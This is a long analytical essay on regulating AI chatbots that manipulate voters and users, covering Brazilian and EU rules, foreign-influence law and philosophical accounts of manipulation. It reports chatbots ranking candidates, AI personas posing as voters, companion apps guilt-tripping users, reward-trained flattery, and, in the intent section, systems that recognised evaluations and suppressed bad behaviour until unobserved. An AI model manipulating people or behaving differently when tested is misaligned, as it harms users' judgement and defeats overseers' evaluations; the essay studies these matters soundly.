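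OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to elicit a particular response. The test was also small, and Anthropic found requests for voting advice in only about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one September week. Still, a company that tells the public its chatbot does not recommend candidates should expect some voters to be in a hurry when they ask for advice.

It is less clear that providing the lists was wrong. They were based on preferences the voters had stated, and it was the user who pressed the chatbot. Yamil Velez, a Columbia political scientist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that we should ask what the alternative is, because most voters will not spend hours researching their options. Velez would prefer tools that draw on a verified database, and cautioned that current ones probably favour more vocal candidates. A voter who asks which candidates oppose the port lease deserves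 a correct answer, even if only one candidate does.

### Brazil's ban on recommendations

Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, reports that Brazil's electoral court approved new rules on 2 March, ahead of October's general elections. The rules forbid providers of AI systems to rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates or parties, "even if requested by the user". The systems also may not express an electoral preference or favour anyone indirectly.

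A regulator can test whether an assistant complies with the ban by asking it questions, without having to find a sponsor, prove intent or decide whether an answer was true. The ban is also the only rule in the comparison that covers the assistant's answers.

Compliance was poor at first. Bahia Notícias' *Chatbots de IA ignoram normas do TSE e tentam influenciar eleitores* reports that most of the five chatbots tested in April ranked candidates by their suitability for areas such as the economy and public safety. *Boca de IA* (2026), by the Brazilian technology institute ITS Rio, compared seven chatbots before and after the ban. The average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66% in March to about 78% in May.

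That increase does not show that the ban backfired. Meta AI went from 0% to 100% after Meta replaced the underlying model in April, while the average for the other six fell from 77% to 74%. ITS Rio also counted every ranking, whatever the criterion, because there was no settled case law on what the ban covers. Its examples include answers that declined to name a best candidate and then listed the contenders with their poll results, which a voter could also find in a newspaper.

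To improve compliance before the vote, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral set out in July how providers, including generative AI providers, must draw up plans for following the rules (*Portaria nº 463, de 27 de julho de 2026*, 2026). But in late September, *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* (Archegas, 2026) still reported difficulties in applying the AI rules.

Even if everyone complied, the ban would be a poor definition of manipulation. It treats a well-sourced comparison that ends in a recommendation the same way as an invented scandal. It also does not cover an assistant that frightens a voter about the port without favouring any candidate or party. A country might reasonably want AI companies to stay out of elections because they talk to so many people, but that concern is about power and does not depend on whether a particular conversation was fair.

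### Anonymous speech and machines

Sponsor disclosure burdens people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the Ohio Elections Commission fined her $100 under a law against unsigned election literature. In *McIntyre v Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down the law by seven votes to two. It reasoned that authors may fear retaliation or simply want privacy, and that an unknown citizen's name does little to help readers judge a leaflet.

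The same court has upheld disclosure for paid political advertising. In *Citizens United v FEC* (2010), in a passage that Hacking, but Legal quotes, it reasoned that transparency helps voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". The two decisions are compatible because the name of a port company that pays for a campaign reveals an interest in the outcome, whereas McIntyre's name would have meant nothing to most of her readers. But someone has to decide when a modest individual effort becomes a campaign. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whose objections Hacking, but Legal discusses, warns that requiring political speakers to identify themselves invites selective enforcement against those the government dislikes.

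American law has not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at an early stage of the case that it is, although she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. That right would be a good argument against a law that stopped people from getting a chatbot's answers, but a weak one against a law requiring disclosure of the sponsor, since users would get the same answer and also learn who sponsored it.

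*McIntyre* protects anonymity partly because speakers may lose their jobs or be shunned by their neighbours. Those reasons do not apply to a machine, but they may apply to the person using it. A dissident who drafts a leaflet with an AI system needs anonymity as much as one who writes it by hand, and should not lose it by using the tool. It therefore matters whether a disclosure rule identifies the user. A notice that a voter is talking to a bot names nobody, so it barely affects the interest that *McIntyre* protects. The Regulatory Review describes "Sue Williamson" and "Ricardo Abbott", who appeared to be ordinary Americans posting pro-Russian opinions on X in 2024. Both were AI-generated personas from a Kremlin-backed bot farm, so labelling them as bots would not have exposed any private citizen.

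A rule requiring sponsors to be named does affect real people, so it needs an exemption for small speakers. Election laws often use payment or spending to separate campaigns from private citizens. That worked tolerably well when reaching a hundred thousand voters was expensive. Now someone with a cheap AI system and a list of phone numbers might hold thousands of private conversations for less than a mailing cost in McIntyre's time. An exemption based on the number of people contacted would protect a leafleter like McIntyre without letting someone who runs bots stay anonymous.

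## Whose influence it is: sponsors, foreignness and intention

A duty to name a chatbot's sponsor helps only if the chatbot has one. To identify a sponsor, FARA officials ask at whose order or request, or under whose direction or control, someone acted. Several parties may fill that role for one AI system at once, and sometimes nobody does.

### Six possible answers

Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that the country should lease the port to a foreign company. The advice could have any of the origins in this table.

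| Who is behind the advice | Example | Order, request, direction or control? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its training guidelines tell the model to favour foreign investment | Yes, direction |
| Operator | Its standing instructions tell the chatbot to support the lease | Yes, direction |
| Advertiser | The port company pays the operator for favourable answers | Yes, a request that the operator carries out |
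| User | The voter asks for the best case for the lease | Yes, a request, but the voter is also the audience |
| State | A foreign ministry uses the chatbot to write to voters | Yes, direction |
| Nobody | The model picked up a liking for such leases from business news | No |

The developer is harder to classify than the table suggests, because it has "control" of its model in the sense that it could retrain it. If that were enough, the developer would be the principal behind every sentence the model writes, including replies that a user tricked it into giving. It makes more sense to look for direction, meaning that the company decided the model should take a side on this kind of question. A developer whose model absorbed the same preference from business news made no such decision, though it may have been careless not to notice.

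A user can also change roles. If the voter has the AI system text the neighbours to argue for the lease, the neighbours become the audience, and they may reasonably want to know who sent the texts.

States often use AI tools made by others. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, finds that influence networks linked to China and Russia have used both foreign and domestic AI tools since at least 2022. One of them, Spamouflage, has run thousands of fake accounts since 2017 under the guidance of China's Ministry of Public Security. It used AI-generated avatars and personas to pose as American voters before the 2022 and 2024 elections. Other operations used OpenAI's tools to produce seemingly authentic comments in English, Chinese and Urdu. Existing law can deal with these cases because the state directs the people who use the software, which makes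 the state the principal rather than OpenAI.

Chinese chatbots are a harder case. Hanhijärvi notes that they tend to reflect the Communist Party's narratives, and that Chinese AI companies must comply with strict censorship requirements. A law that forbids certain answers about Xinjiang is arguably a direction to the developer on that subject. But the law applies to all such companies, and a developer that obeys it at home may export the resulting chatbot without being asked to persuade foreigners. The argument for state direction is also much weaker for subjects the censors don't care about, which may include the port.

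### What "foreign" could mean for a machine

Foreign-influence laws also require the principal to be foreign. For AI, "foreign" might refer to where a company made the system, an interest at odds with the user's, or a speaker outside the political community.

An official could apply a rule about foreign-made systems fairly easily, and the worry behind it is reasonable, since a model may carry the assumptions of the place that produced it. According to Hanhijärvi, Chinese military researchers likewise worry about using AI tools with Western "biases" coded into them. But in most countries nearly every leading assistant is foreign-made, so the rule would cover a chatbot helping a child with fractions. It would also cover a Chinese model that a local charity had downloaded, retrained and tested for slant. It would miss a domestic operator with a secret instruction, and Russia-linked networks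 whenever they used an American model to deceive Americans. Those networks depend on tools from the open market because Russia can't devote significant resources to building its own.

A conflict of interest is closer to what a user would want to know about. An insurer's chatbot that recommends exercise to cut the insurer's costs has such a conflict, even if the insurer and the customer live in the same street. Taken literally, though, this reading covers any shop whose chatbot tries to get a good price. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) points out that firms profit from keeping users engaged, so nearly every commercial chatbot has some conflict of interest. The reading also leaves out manipulation for the user's own good, such as tricking somebody into a healthier diet. And it departs from the laws it is meant to translate, which do not require a conflict. In the Australian Parliament's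 example, the woman who secretly promotes free trade on behalf of Country D commits an offence even if both countries would gain from it.

The third reading follows Ohlin's argument that an election belongs to a particular people. An AI system can't vote and doesn't have to live with the result, so it is an outsider everywhere. This explains what is wrong with bots that pose as local voters. However, an AI system that gives a voter an honest summary of both sides is equally an outsider, so the reading cannot separate good persuasion from bad. It also treats the machine as the speaker when a citizen may be speaking through it. If we count the citizen as the speaker instead, the rule doesn't cover a local businessman with a thousand deceptive bots, because he is a member of the community.

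Of the three, the conflict of interest is the most useful, but it needs narrowing. The user's complaint is strongest when a hidden principal, whether foreign or domestic, has directed the chatbot towards a goal that the user doesn't know about.

### Toma's proposal to judge effects

Toma (2025), in *Algorithmic Foreign Influence*, thinks the law should cover influence even when it has no hidden principal. His main example is TikTok in Kenya before the 2022 general election. Researchers at the Mozilla Foundation identified more than 130 videos containing ethnic hate speech and other inflammatory content, which together had over 4 million views. TikTok's recommendation system, which was trained abroad and optimised for engagement, had amplified the videos, and the researchers found no foreign directive behind this.

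Toma argues that such systems can have results equivalent to interference even though nobody intended them. He would create a legal category, "algorithmic foreign influence", for the measurable effects of systems that companies train, host or govern abroad, such as shaping political debate, suppressing civic expression and making some languages or cultures less visible. In the United States, Congress could extend FARA to foreign platforms with "measurable civic influence". Developers, hosts and operators would face disclosure duties and oversight, but the systems would not be criminalised. He also proposes impact assessments and independent audits to check, for example, whether a system amplifies some voices and suppresses dissent.

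Toma's version drops the link between agent and principal that made FARA workable. That link limits the law to people who act for someone else, and it gives them something to disclose. A foreign developer with no principal could disclose only that it is foreign, which most users could find out already. "Measurable civic influence" would cover any foreign system popular enough to matter, including one that left voters better informed. That breadth would add to Robinson's worry about selective enforcement. The European Court of Human Rights objected when Russia treated foreign funding as foreign control, and foreign training is even weaker evidence of control.

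If interference is judged by its effects, it is also hard to explain why it matters that the influence is foreign. Toma's examples include American platforms that spread disinformation or polarised politics in Brazil and the Philippines, and antisemitic output from the chatbot Grok. An algorithm that stirs up ethnic hatred before a Kenyan election does the same damage whether a Kenyan or a foreign company built it.

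Toma replies with an analogy from environmental law. A factory operator can be liable for pollution without proof of intent or negligence. Nobody needs to establish on whose behalf the factory polluted the river, because the operator ran it, profited from it and was best placed to prevent the spill. The same reasons apply to a company that releases an AI system. An agency test may even reward companies for not looking closely at what their systems do, since they can truthfully say that they never told the system to do anything.

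This answers half of the objection well, because strict liability (responsibility without fault) shows that the law can identify a responsible party without finding a principal. But a claimant still has to prove harm. An inspector can measure a chemical in a river and compare it with a legal limit, whereas there is no agreed limit for changes in political opinion, and some of those changes are improvements. A regulator applying Toma's test would have to decide which changes were bad, and a line based on methods was attractive because it would avoid that sort of political judgement. Strict liability would work better for harms that people can recognise whatever their politics, such as a chatbot giving voters the wrong registration deadline. Toma's proposal is at least mild, because registration would cost a company much less than damages.

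### Why offences require intention

Criminal offences usually require a guilty state of mind because a conviction is a form of blame. A person who unknowingly repeats a foreign government's message may say the same words as a paid agent but doesn't deserve the same punishment. The requirement also lets people deal with foreigners without fearing that an innocent conversation will be a crime. Division 92 therefore requires the defendant to be at least reckless about the influence.

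Krook warns that it may be hard or even impossible to prove that an AI system has criminal intent. He discusses a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which reportedly reinforced his despair about the climate and suggested that they would live together in heaven. His widow believes he would still be alive without the chatbot. In an open letter, academics argued that a human who behaved this way would have been guilty of incitement to suicide.

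In other areas of law, manipulation or deception can be unlawful without intent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in Britain. Most American laws on deceptive trade practices don't require intent either, although courts treat it as key evidence. These rules protect markets or consumers, and breaking them need not carry the stigma of a serious crime.

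With AI, a court could look for a guilty state of mind in the company or for something equivalent in the system. Looking at the company is simpler. Suppose a developer rewards its model for keeping people in conversation, knows there is a substantial risk that this will teach the model to manipulate them, and releases it without checking. The developer is reckless in the ordinary sense, and the court does not have to decide whether the model intended anything. Recklessness would not cover a company that tested carefully and still missed the problem.

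### Something like intention in a trained system

Carroll and colleagues propose a way to describe a system's intent without attributing a mind to it. They say a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not excuse its designers.

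One version they describe is by co-author Hal Ashton, who based it on criminal law. A system intends a result if it had other actions available, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. For a chatbot that raises a voter's fear of losing a job, three of these conditions seem feasible to check. The chatbot could have quoted trade figures instead, it can see the voter's agreement in the next message, and it benefits from that agreement, in the relevant sense, if the developer rewarded agreement in training. Foresight is harder to check because it depends on how the model represents the world internally, which outsiders can't read directly.

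A behavioural test avoids some of this difficulty. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system adapts in a way that maintains or increases its influence over a person, its behaviour looks like the result of planning. A tester could simulate voters who are identical except that some are persuaded when the chatbot mentions unemployment and others only by figures about trade. A chatbot that mentioned unemployment to everybody might just be repeating a common argument. If it learned during each conversation which approach worked, and dropped the figures as soon as a voter showed fear, it would be behaving as if it intended to win agreement with little regard for the method.

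That resembles recklessness in a person. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, argues that people can manipulate without being aware that they intend to, if they pursue an aim and are reckless about the means. A good teacher also changes approach when a pupil is confused, so adaptation alone can't be the test. The tester has to look at what the chatbot does to win agreement, such as continuing to appeal to the fear after the voter has given a good reason to think the job is safe.

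A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) mentions systems that learned to recognise an evaluation, stopped their undesired behaviour and resumed it afterwards. A test that finds no undesired behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than a test that finds some.

### The four aspects of Carroll and colleagues

Intent is one of four aspects that Carroll and colleagues use to describe manipulation by AI systems.

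| Aspect | What it means | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Changing people increases the system's reward in training | A diagram tracing how the system's actions affect its reward | A system may not act on an incentive, and may manipulate without one |
| Intent | The system acts as if planning towards an objective | Behaviour that adapts to keep its influence | Researchers don't agree on how to measure it |
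| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Asking people, or testing how well they understand the system | People may be mistaken, and it is unclear what they need to know |
| Harm | The influence leaves the person worse off | A comparison with what would have happened otherwise | Deciding what counts as worse is a value judgement |

When nobody has instructed an AI system to influence people, its incentives are the closest thing it has to a sponsor. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot using users' approval ratings as the reward. The chatbot's words affect a user's mood, and the mood affects the rating, so the chatbot has an incentive to influence the mood. It could learn to flatter users without anyone ordering it to. But the developer chose the reward, and an auditor could examine that choice much as a FARA official examines a contract.

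An incentive to manipulate does not prove that a model manipulates, because training may never produce the tactic that would earn more reward. A model may also reproduce manipulative dialogue from novels in its training data without any incentive to do so. But examining incentives is useful for prevention, because a developer can change them before release.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is likely to be a prerequisite for manipulation, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Franklin and colleagues apply the same ideas to the EU's draft law but are more cautious, since a guilt trip can work on someone who recognizes it. The companion apps that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye support this caution, because users could see the pressure and were still free to leave.

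A test based on harm has the same problem as Toma's proposal. To say that a chatbot harmed a voter's judgement about the port, someone has to estimate what the voter would have believed without the chatbot. People also change their minds on their own, and Carroll and colleagues ask what follows if people's views would have become more polarised anyway. They expect any attempt to define harmful changes in belief to be politically fraught.

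### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

EU legislators have nevertheless written a ban. Under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, a practice is illegal if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
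4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban does not mention a principal, and it applies whether or not anyone involved is foreign. It covers both providers (roughly, the developers) and deployers (roughly, the operators). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The main guide to these words is the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). Subliminal techniques include images that flash past too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques include messages tailored to exploit an individual's weaknesses, and deceptive ones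 include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice. The guidelines also extend the ban to techniques that people are aware of but can't resist. This makes the ban wider than Turnbull's formula, which has no category for open pressure short of coercion.

The European Commission does not read "purposefully" as requiring intention. A technique qualifies if it is designed to undermine someone's free choice or objectively aims to do so, and the aim may be the system's own. Citing Carroll and colleagues, the Commission explains in its guidelines that a system may learn manipulation from its training data whether or not the provider intends it. In one of the Commission's examples, a provider builds a well-being chatbot to encourage healthy habits, but the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water. The chatbot is illegal if a heart attack is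 a reasonably likely result and the provider has not taken appropriate precautions.

The ban exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided that the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. This is a slightly odd reading of "purposefully", because a company's precautions don't change its system's purpose. In practice, the exception makes the ban resemble a negligence rule, under which a company is responsible for harm it could reasonably have foreseen and didn't do enough to prevent. That is stricter than Division 92, which requires the defendant to have at least known of the risk, and more lenient than the strict liability Toma has in mind.

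### Significant harm and political persuasion

The harm condition narrows the ban considerably. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and says that wider harm to society may sometimes compound them. It also wants the ban interpreted narrowly because the fines are high. Under Recital 29 of the Act, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as those in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law.

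If a chatbot invents an audit of the port company and a user relies on it to put their savings into the company's shares, the loss could be a significant financial harm. If the user relies on it to vote for a candidate who supports the lease, the deception is the same, but it is hard to find a harm of the listed types. A regulator could argue that corrupting an election harms a large group of people, and the guidelines do name elections as a sensitive context when they discuss chatbots that make things up, but the argument would be difficult in a single case. Division 92 has the opposite limits, since it does not require political influence to cause harm but does not cover deception with a purely commercial purpose.

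Slow changes are also difficult to bring under the ban. Franklin and colleagues wanted it to cover preferences as well as behaviour, because a system could change what people want now and affect what they do much later. The final text still refers only to behaviour, though the guidelines explain this as including the formation of opinions and beliefs. Krook accepts that the Act covers harms that build up over time, but doubts that it will prevent them when each conversation seems insignificant. He is also sceptical of AI labels, since users can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is an AI. The guidelines are more positive about labels, but acknowledge that people may still be deceived despite them.

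### Enforcement by late 2026

The ban has applied since February 2025, but there seems to have been no public decision yet that a chatbot violated Article 5(1)(a). In September 2026 the Danish regulator announced that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which included the telemarketing industry (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). The following month, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on what it called the first test of the EU's AI rules. That test concerned OpenAI and Anthropic systems that had hacked outside organisations, and did not involve persuasion.

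Companies may feel more immediate pressure from other rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act already regulate manipulation that uses personal data or takes place on online platforms. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot the EU added to a list of digital services under stricter legal scrutiny.

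The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced a more specific prohibition in December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. An inspector can recognise such images without deciding whether a technique impaired anyone's judgement.

The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would regulate the design of conversations more directly. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 5(1) was not written with chatbot relationships in mind. The proposal would require providers of AI companions that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and this duty would extend to general chatbots. A regulator would not need to find a sponsor or prove that anyone meant to create the dependency, but would still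 have to say where engagement ends and dependency begins. Roeingh also asks how a provider can test for a harm that may appear only after months of use.

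## What philosophers take manipulation to be

New Zealand's Act and the EU's ban both use the word "manipulative", but neither defines it. Philosophers have been trying to define manipulation since the late 1970s and still disagree. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate, separates two questions: which influences are manipulative, and when manipulation is wrong. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's fears to find a hidden bomb seems to be manipulating the terrorist, but few people would call that wrong on balance. The five accounts below mainly answer the first question. Lawmakers have to answer both, because they must identify the conduct they forbid and have a good reason to forbid it.

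### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as imposing "a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it, or if it undermines assumptions that people can usually rely on. The manipulator must also intend to hide it. Manipulators typically exploit a weakness, such as a bias or a low mood, but the definition doesn't require this.

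The argument starts by contrasting manipulation with persuasion and coercion. A persuader offers you an argument and leaves the choice to you. A coercer removes your acceptable options by threatening you, but you still know what is happening and can explain afterwards why you gave in. A manipulator interferes with how you decide, so you act for reasons that someone else planted.

Susser and colleagues illustrate this with a martini lover who ought not to drink. One group of friends parades the finest martinis in front of the martini lover, who gives in. Another group knows that the martini lover worries about gaining weight, so they leave articles about the calories in alcohol where the martini lover will see them, and the martini lover decides not to drink. On this account, only the second group manipulates, even though it brings about the better decision. The martini lover could recognise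 and resist the first group's temptation, but did not know that the second group was exerting any influence.

*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) discusses a counterexample by the philosopher Moti Gorin. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other openly wants her to relapse, so he drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness. She relapses and loses the promotion. This looks like cruel manipulation, even though the colleague hides nothing.

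Among the legal criteria, covertness is obviously the closest, and Australia's targeted-person offence is a better match than the general one.

### Getting round reason

On an older and more common view, manipulation either bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. DeepMind's working definition is of this type. Subliminal advertising would bypass reason if it worked as well as people imagine, but it almost certainly doesn't. Gorin (2014) gives an example of subversion in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* Officials want to pass a security bill that will tighten their grip on power, so they frighten the public through a compliant press. Frightened citizens give too much weight to their own safety, and the bill passes with little opposition.

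Gorin sets out this view in order to reject it. In one of his counterexamples, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on that issue. She uses polls to find out which other policies are popular, argues persuasively for them and wins. Once in office, she aggressively cuts emissions, which most of her voters oppose. Gorin allows us to assume that the popular policies were also the right ones. In that case, the voters had good reasons to support her and acted on those reasons, yet she seems to have manipulated them.

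In another example, someone gives a friend two months of sound advice to build trust for an enormous lie, but has to leave the country before telling it. Gorin thinks the advice was still manipulative. A chatbot could follow a similar plan by answering a thousand questions accurately and then using the trust it has earned to recommend the port lease.

The view also seems to count too many things as manipulation. Dressing up for a date works on the other person's emotions, and graphic pictures of the effects of smoking work on a viewer's emotions even if they add no information. We could avoid this by counting appropriate emotions as part of reason. But then we would need a way to tell which emotional appeals are appropriate, which is what the definition was supposed to provide.

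The EU's ban comes close to this account, unlike covertness, deception and coercion, because it refers to subliminal techniques and to impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. Australian law might still treat Gorin's candidate and his false friend as deceptive, because the Code's definition covers deception about intentions. But it would do so because of what they planned, not because they damaged anyone's reasoning.

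### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In a 1996 paper, Noggle defined manipulation in terms of norms that differ by state of mind. A belief ought to be true, an emotion ought to suit the situation, and a person's attention ought to go to what matters most for a choice. He defined manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". Deception is therefore one kind of manipulation, the kind that aims at false beliefs.

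The best example of manipulation is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*. Iago gives Othello a false belief about his wife, but he also makes him quick to suspect her and jealous out of proportion to the evidence. A definition limited to lies would miss much of what Iago does.

In Noggle's original version, a manipulator tries to produce a state that the manipulator considers faulty. Others think the standard for what counts as faulty should be objective. The difference matters if, for example, a campaigner sincerely but wrongly believes that a foreign port company will sack every docker, and frightens voters by telling them so. On the original version, the campaigner is mistaken but isn't manipulating anyone. On an objective version, the voters' fear is excessive, and the campaigner may be manipulating them despite being sincere.

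Nagging is a difficult case for either version. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times a day does not give the parent any false belief or unsuitable emotion. Noggle has since revised the theory to deal with this, and defends the revised theory in a 2025 book and in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). It holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that one possible mistake is to act against your better judgement. The worn-out parent still thinks the phone is a bad idea but buys it anyway. This explains some cases well, but another parent might calmly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. It is hard to see what mistake that parent has made, though the nagging was the same.

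Deception is the closest legal criterion to manipulation, but it is much narrower. A chatbot could use true statements to make a voter far more afraid than the facts justify. This would produce a faulty emotion without necessarily deceiving anyone in the legal sense.

### Pressure short of coercion

Nagging is easier to explain if manipulation is a kind of pressure. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagined a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is best, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King count such cases, which lie between rational persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

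Iago is a counterexample to this view, because he gets what he wants without pressuring Othello. Most writers who hold the view accept the point and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. But even that may be too broad. A friend who truthfully says she will be hurt if you miss her wedding puts you under pressure to go, but she also gives you an excellent reason. Joel Rudinow, in one of the earliest papers on the subject, counted pressure as manipulative only when it is directed at a supposed weakness that will make the person unable to resist. By that standard, the friend would not be manipulating you in most cases.

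This account covers pressure that falls short of coercion, the nearest legal criterion. The guilt-inducing messages from companion apps fit it better than they fit any legal definition of a threat. Among the interference laws, however, only New Zealand's Act lists manipulative behaviour as an example of coercive conduct.

Some philosophers say that manipulation is either pressure or trickery. This view covers most of the examples, but it doesn't explain why we use the same word for both.

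### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk explains manipulation by the manipulator's attitude. On his account, someone manipulates if they use a method to get another person to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method will show that person any reasons for it. The manipulator doesn't have to believe the reasons are bad. A car salesman may sincerely think a car suits the buyer, but he is manipulating if he appeals to the buyer's vanity only because doing so sells cars.

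This plausibly explains why Gorin's candidate is manipulative. Her arguments were good, but she picked them because they would win votes, and she would have picked bad ones if those had worked better.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk 2024) argues that the account also suits machines. Some website owners use software that tests different page designs and automatically adopts whichever sells most. That design may make a subscription exhausting to cancel. The owner never intended to trick or pressure anybody, but was indifferent to how the design worked. A chatbot trained to win agreement by any effective method would be manipulative for the same reason, and nobody would have to prove that it intended anything.

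The drawback of Klenk's account is that it defines manipulation very widely. Parents often get small children to do things without showing them the reasons, because the children are too young to understand. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation and adds that it is often permissible, since he doesn't use the word as a criticism. The account also seems to include a job applicant who wears a good suit, because the applicant chose the suit for its effect and the employer learns very little from it about how well the applicant will work. This case is more of a problem, because Klenk himself says that it doesn't look like manipulation.

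No legal criterion for the *means* of interference closely matches what Klenk describes, which looks more like recklessness or negligence. The law treats these as states of mind, which are also difficult to infer from a transcript. Klenk points out that the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" could belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation, and he doubts that software could tell which from the words alone.

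### An open guilt trip

The best-known objection to the hidden-influence account is a case by Anne Barnhill, which Klenk quotes. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. Over a weekend together, he keeps saying things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she ought to. She feels guilty and cancels the trip.

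Janice knows what her father wants and can hear how he is trying to get it. Even so, most people would say he manipulated her, which suggests that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden.

Susser and colleagues reply that blatant guilt trips aren't manipulation. If Janice knows that her father is trying to make her feel guilty, she can weigh this like any other fact when she decides what to do. He has coerced her if she can't resist the guilt, and persuaded her with a bad reason if she can resist but doesn't. Either way, she still makes the decision herself, as did the martini lover whose friends put the drinks in plain view.

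This reply is consistent, but it counts too much as coercion. Mike has not threatened to do anything, and a feeling that Janice can't shake off doesn't leave her without acceptable options. The reply also assumes that people can correct for an influence once they have noticed it. In another of Klenk's examples, a marketing expert who has no plans to have children sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her decision.

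Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a sneaky salesman's appeal to pride stops being manipulation as soon as the customer sees through it, even though the salesman has done nothing differently. Susser and colleagues can answer this objection because they distinguish manipulation, which has to succeed, from a "manipulative practice", a strategy that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people. The salesman's attempt to hide what he is doing is a manipulative practice whether or not it fools the customer.

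The dispute over Janice is partly about a word, since Susser and colleagues can call the father's behaviour wrong without calling it manipulation. But the choice of word matters for lawmakers, because a ban on manipulation that followed their definition would not cover a companion app that openly tries to make its users feel guilty for leaving.

### A teacher's hidden method

In the second test case, which contrasts with the first, a mathematics teacher opens a lesson with a problem that the weakest pupils can solve, because early success will keep them trying. She then calls on a boy who she knows will make a common mistake, so that the class can work out what went wrong. She doesn't tell the pupils she planned any of this. By the end of the lesson, they understand the theorem and can prove it for themselves.

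The pupils don't know how the teacher influenced them, and the lesson might work less well if she told them. Taken literally, the hidden-influence account implies that she manipulated them. That seems wrong, unless "manipulation" is used so broadly that it no longer implies criticism.

Susser and colleagues have a good reply to cases like this. Cass Sunstein argued that "hidden" is too hard to define, and asked whether a government that puts shocking pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology behind them. They answer that it need not, because people can easily guess that health officials are using fear and disgust to discourage smoking. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed the officials to turn smokers into drinkers, people's usual assumptions would be false, and the influence would be hidden in the relevant sense.

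Similarly, the pupils can rightly assume that their teacher has planned the lesson to help them learn mathematics, even if they don't know how it will. If a port company had paid her to choose exercises that make foreign leases look profitable, their assumption would be false even if every sum were correct.

The table shows how each account treats the two cases.

| Account | Janice's father | The teacher |
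|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Not manipulation, because Janice can see what he is doing | Manipulation if "hidden" means unnoticed, but not if it means contrary to reliable assumptions |
| Getting round reason | Manipulation only if guilt stops Janice from judging the trip properly | Not manipulation |
| Faulty state of mind | Not manipulation by Noggle's original standard, because Mike thinks the guilt is appropriate; manipulation by an objective standard if it is excessive | Not manipulation |
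| Pressure | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Carelessness about reasons | Manipulation | Not manipulation, because she chose a method that shows the pupils why the theorem is true |

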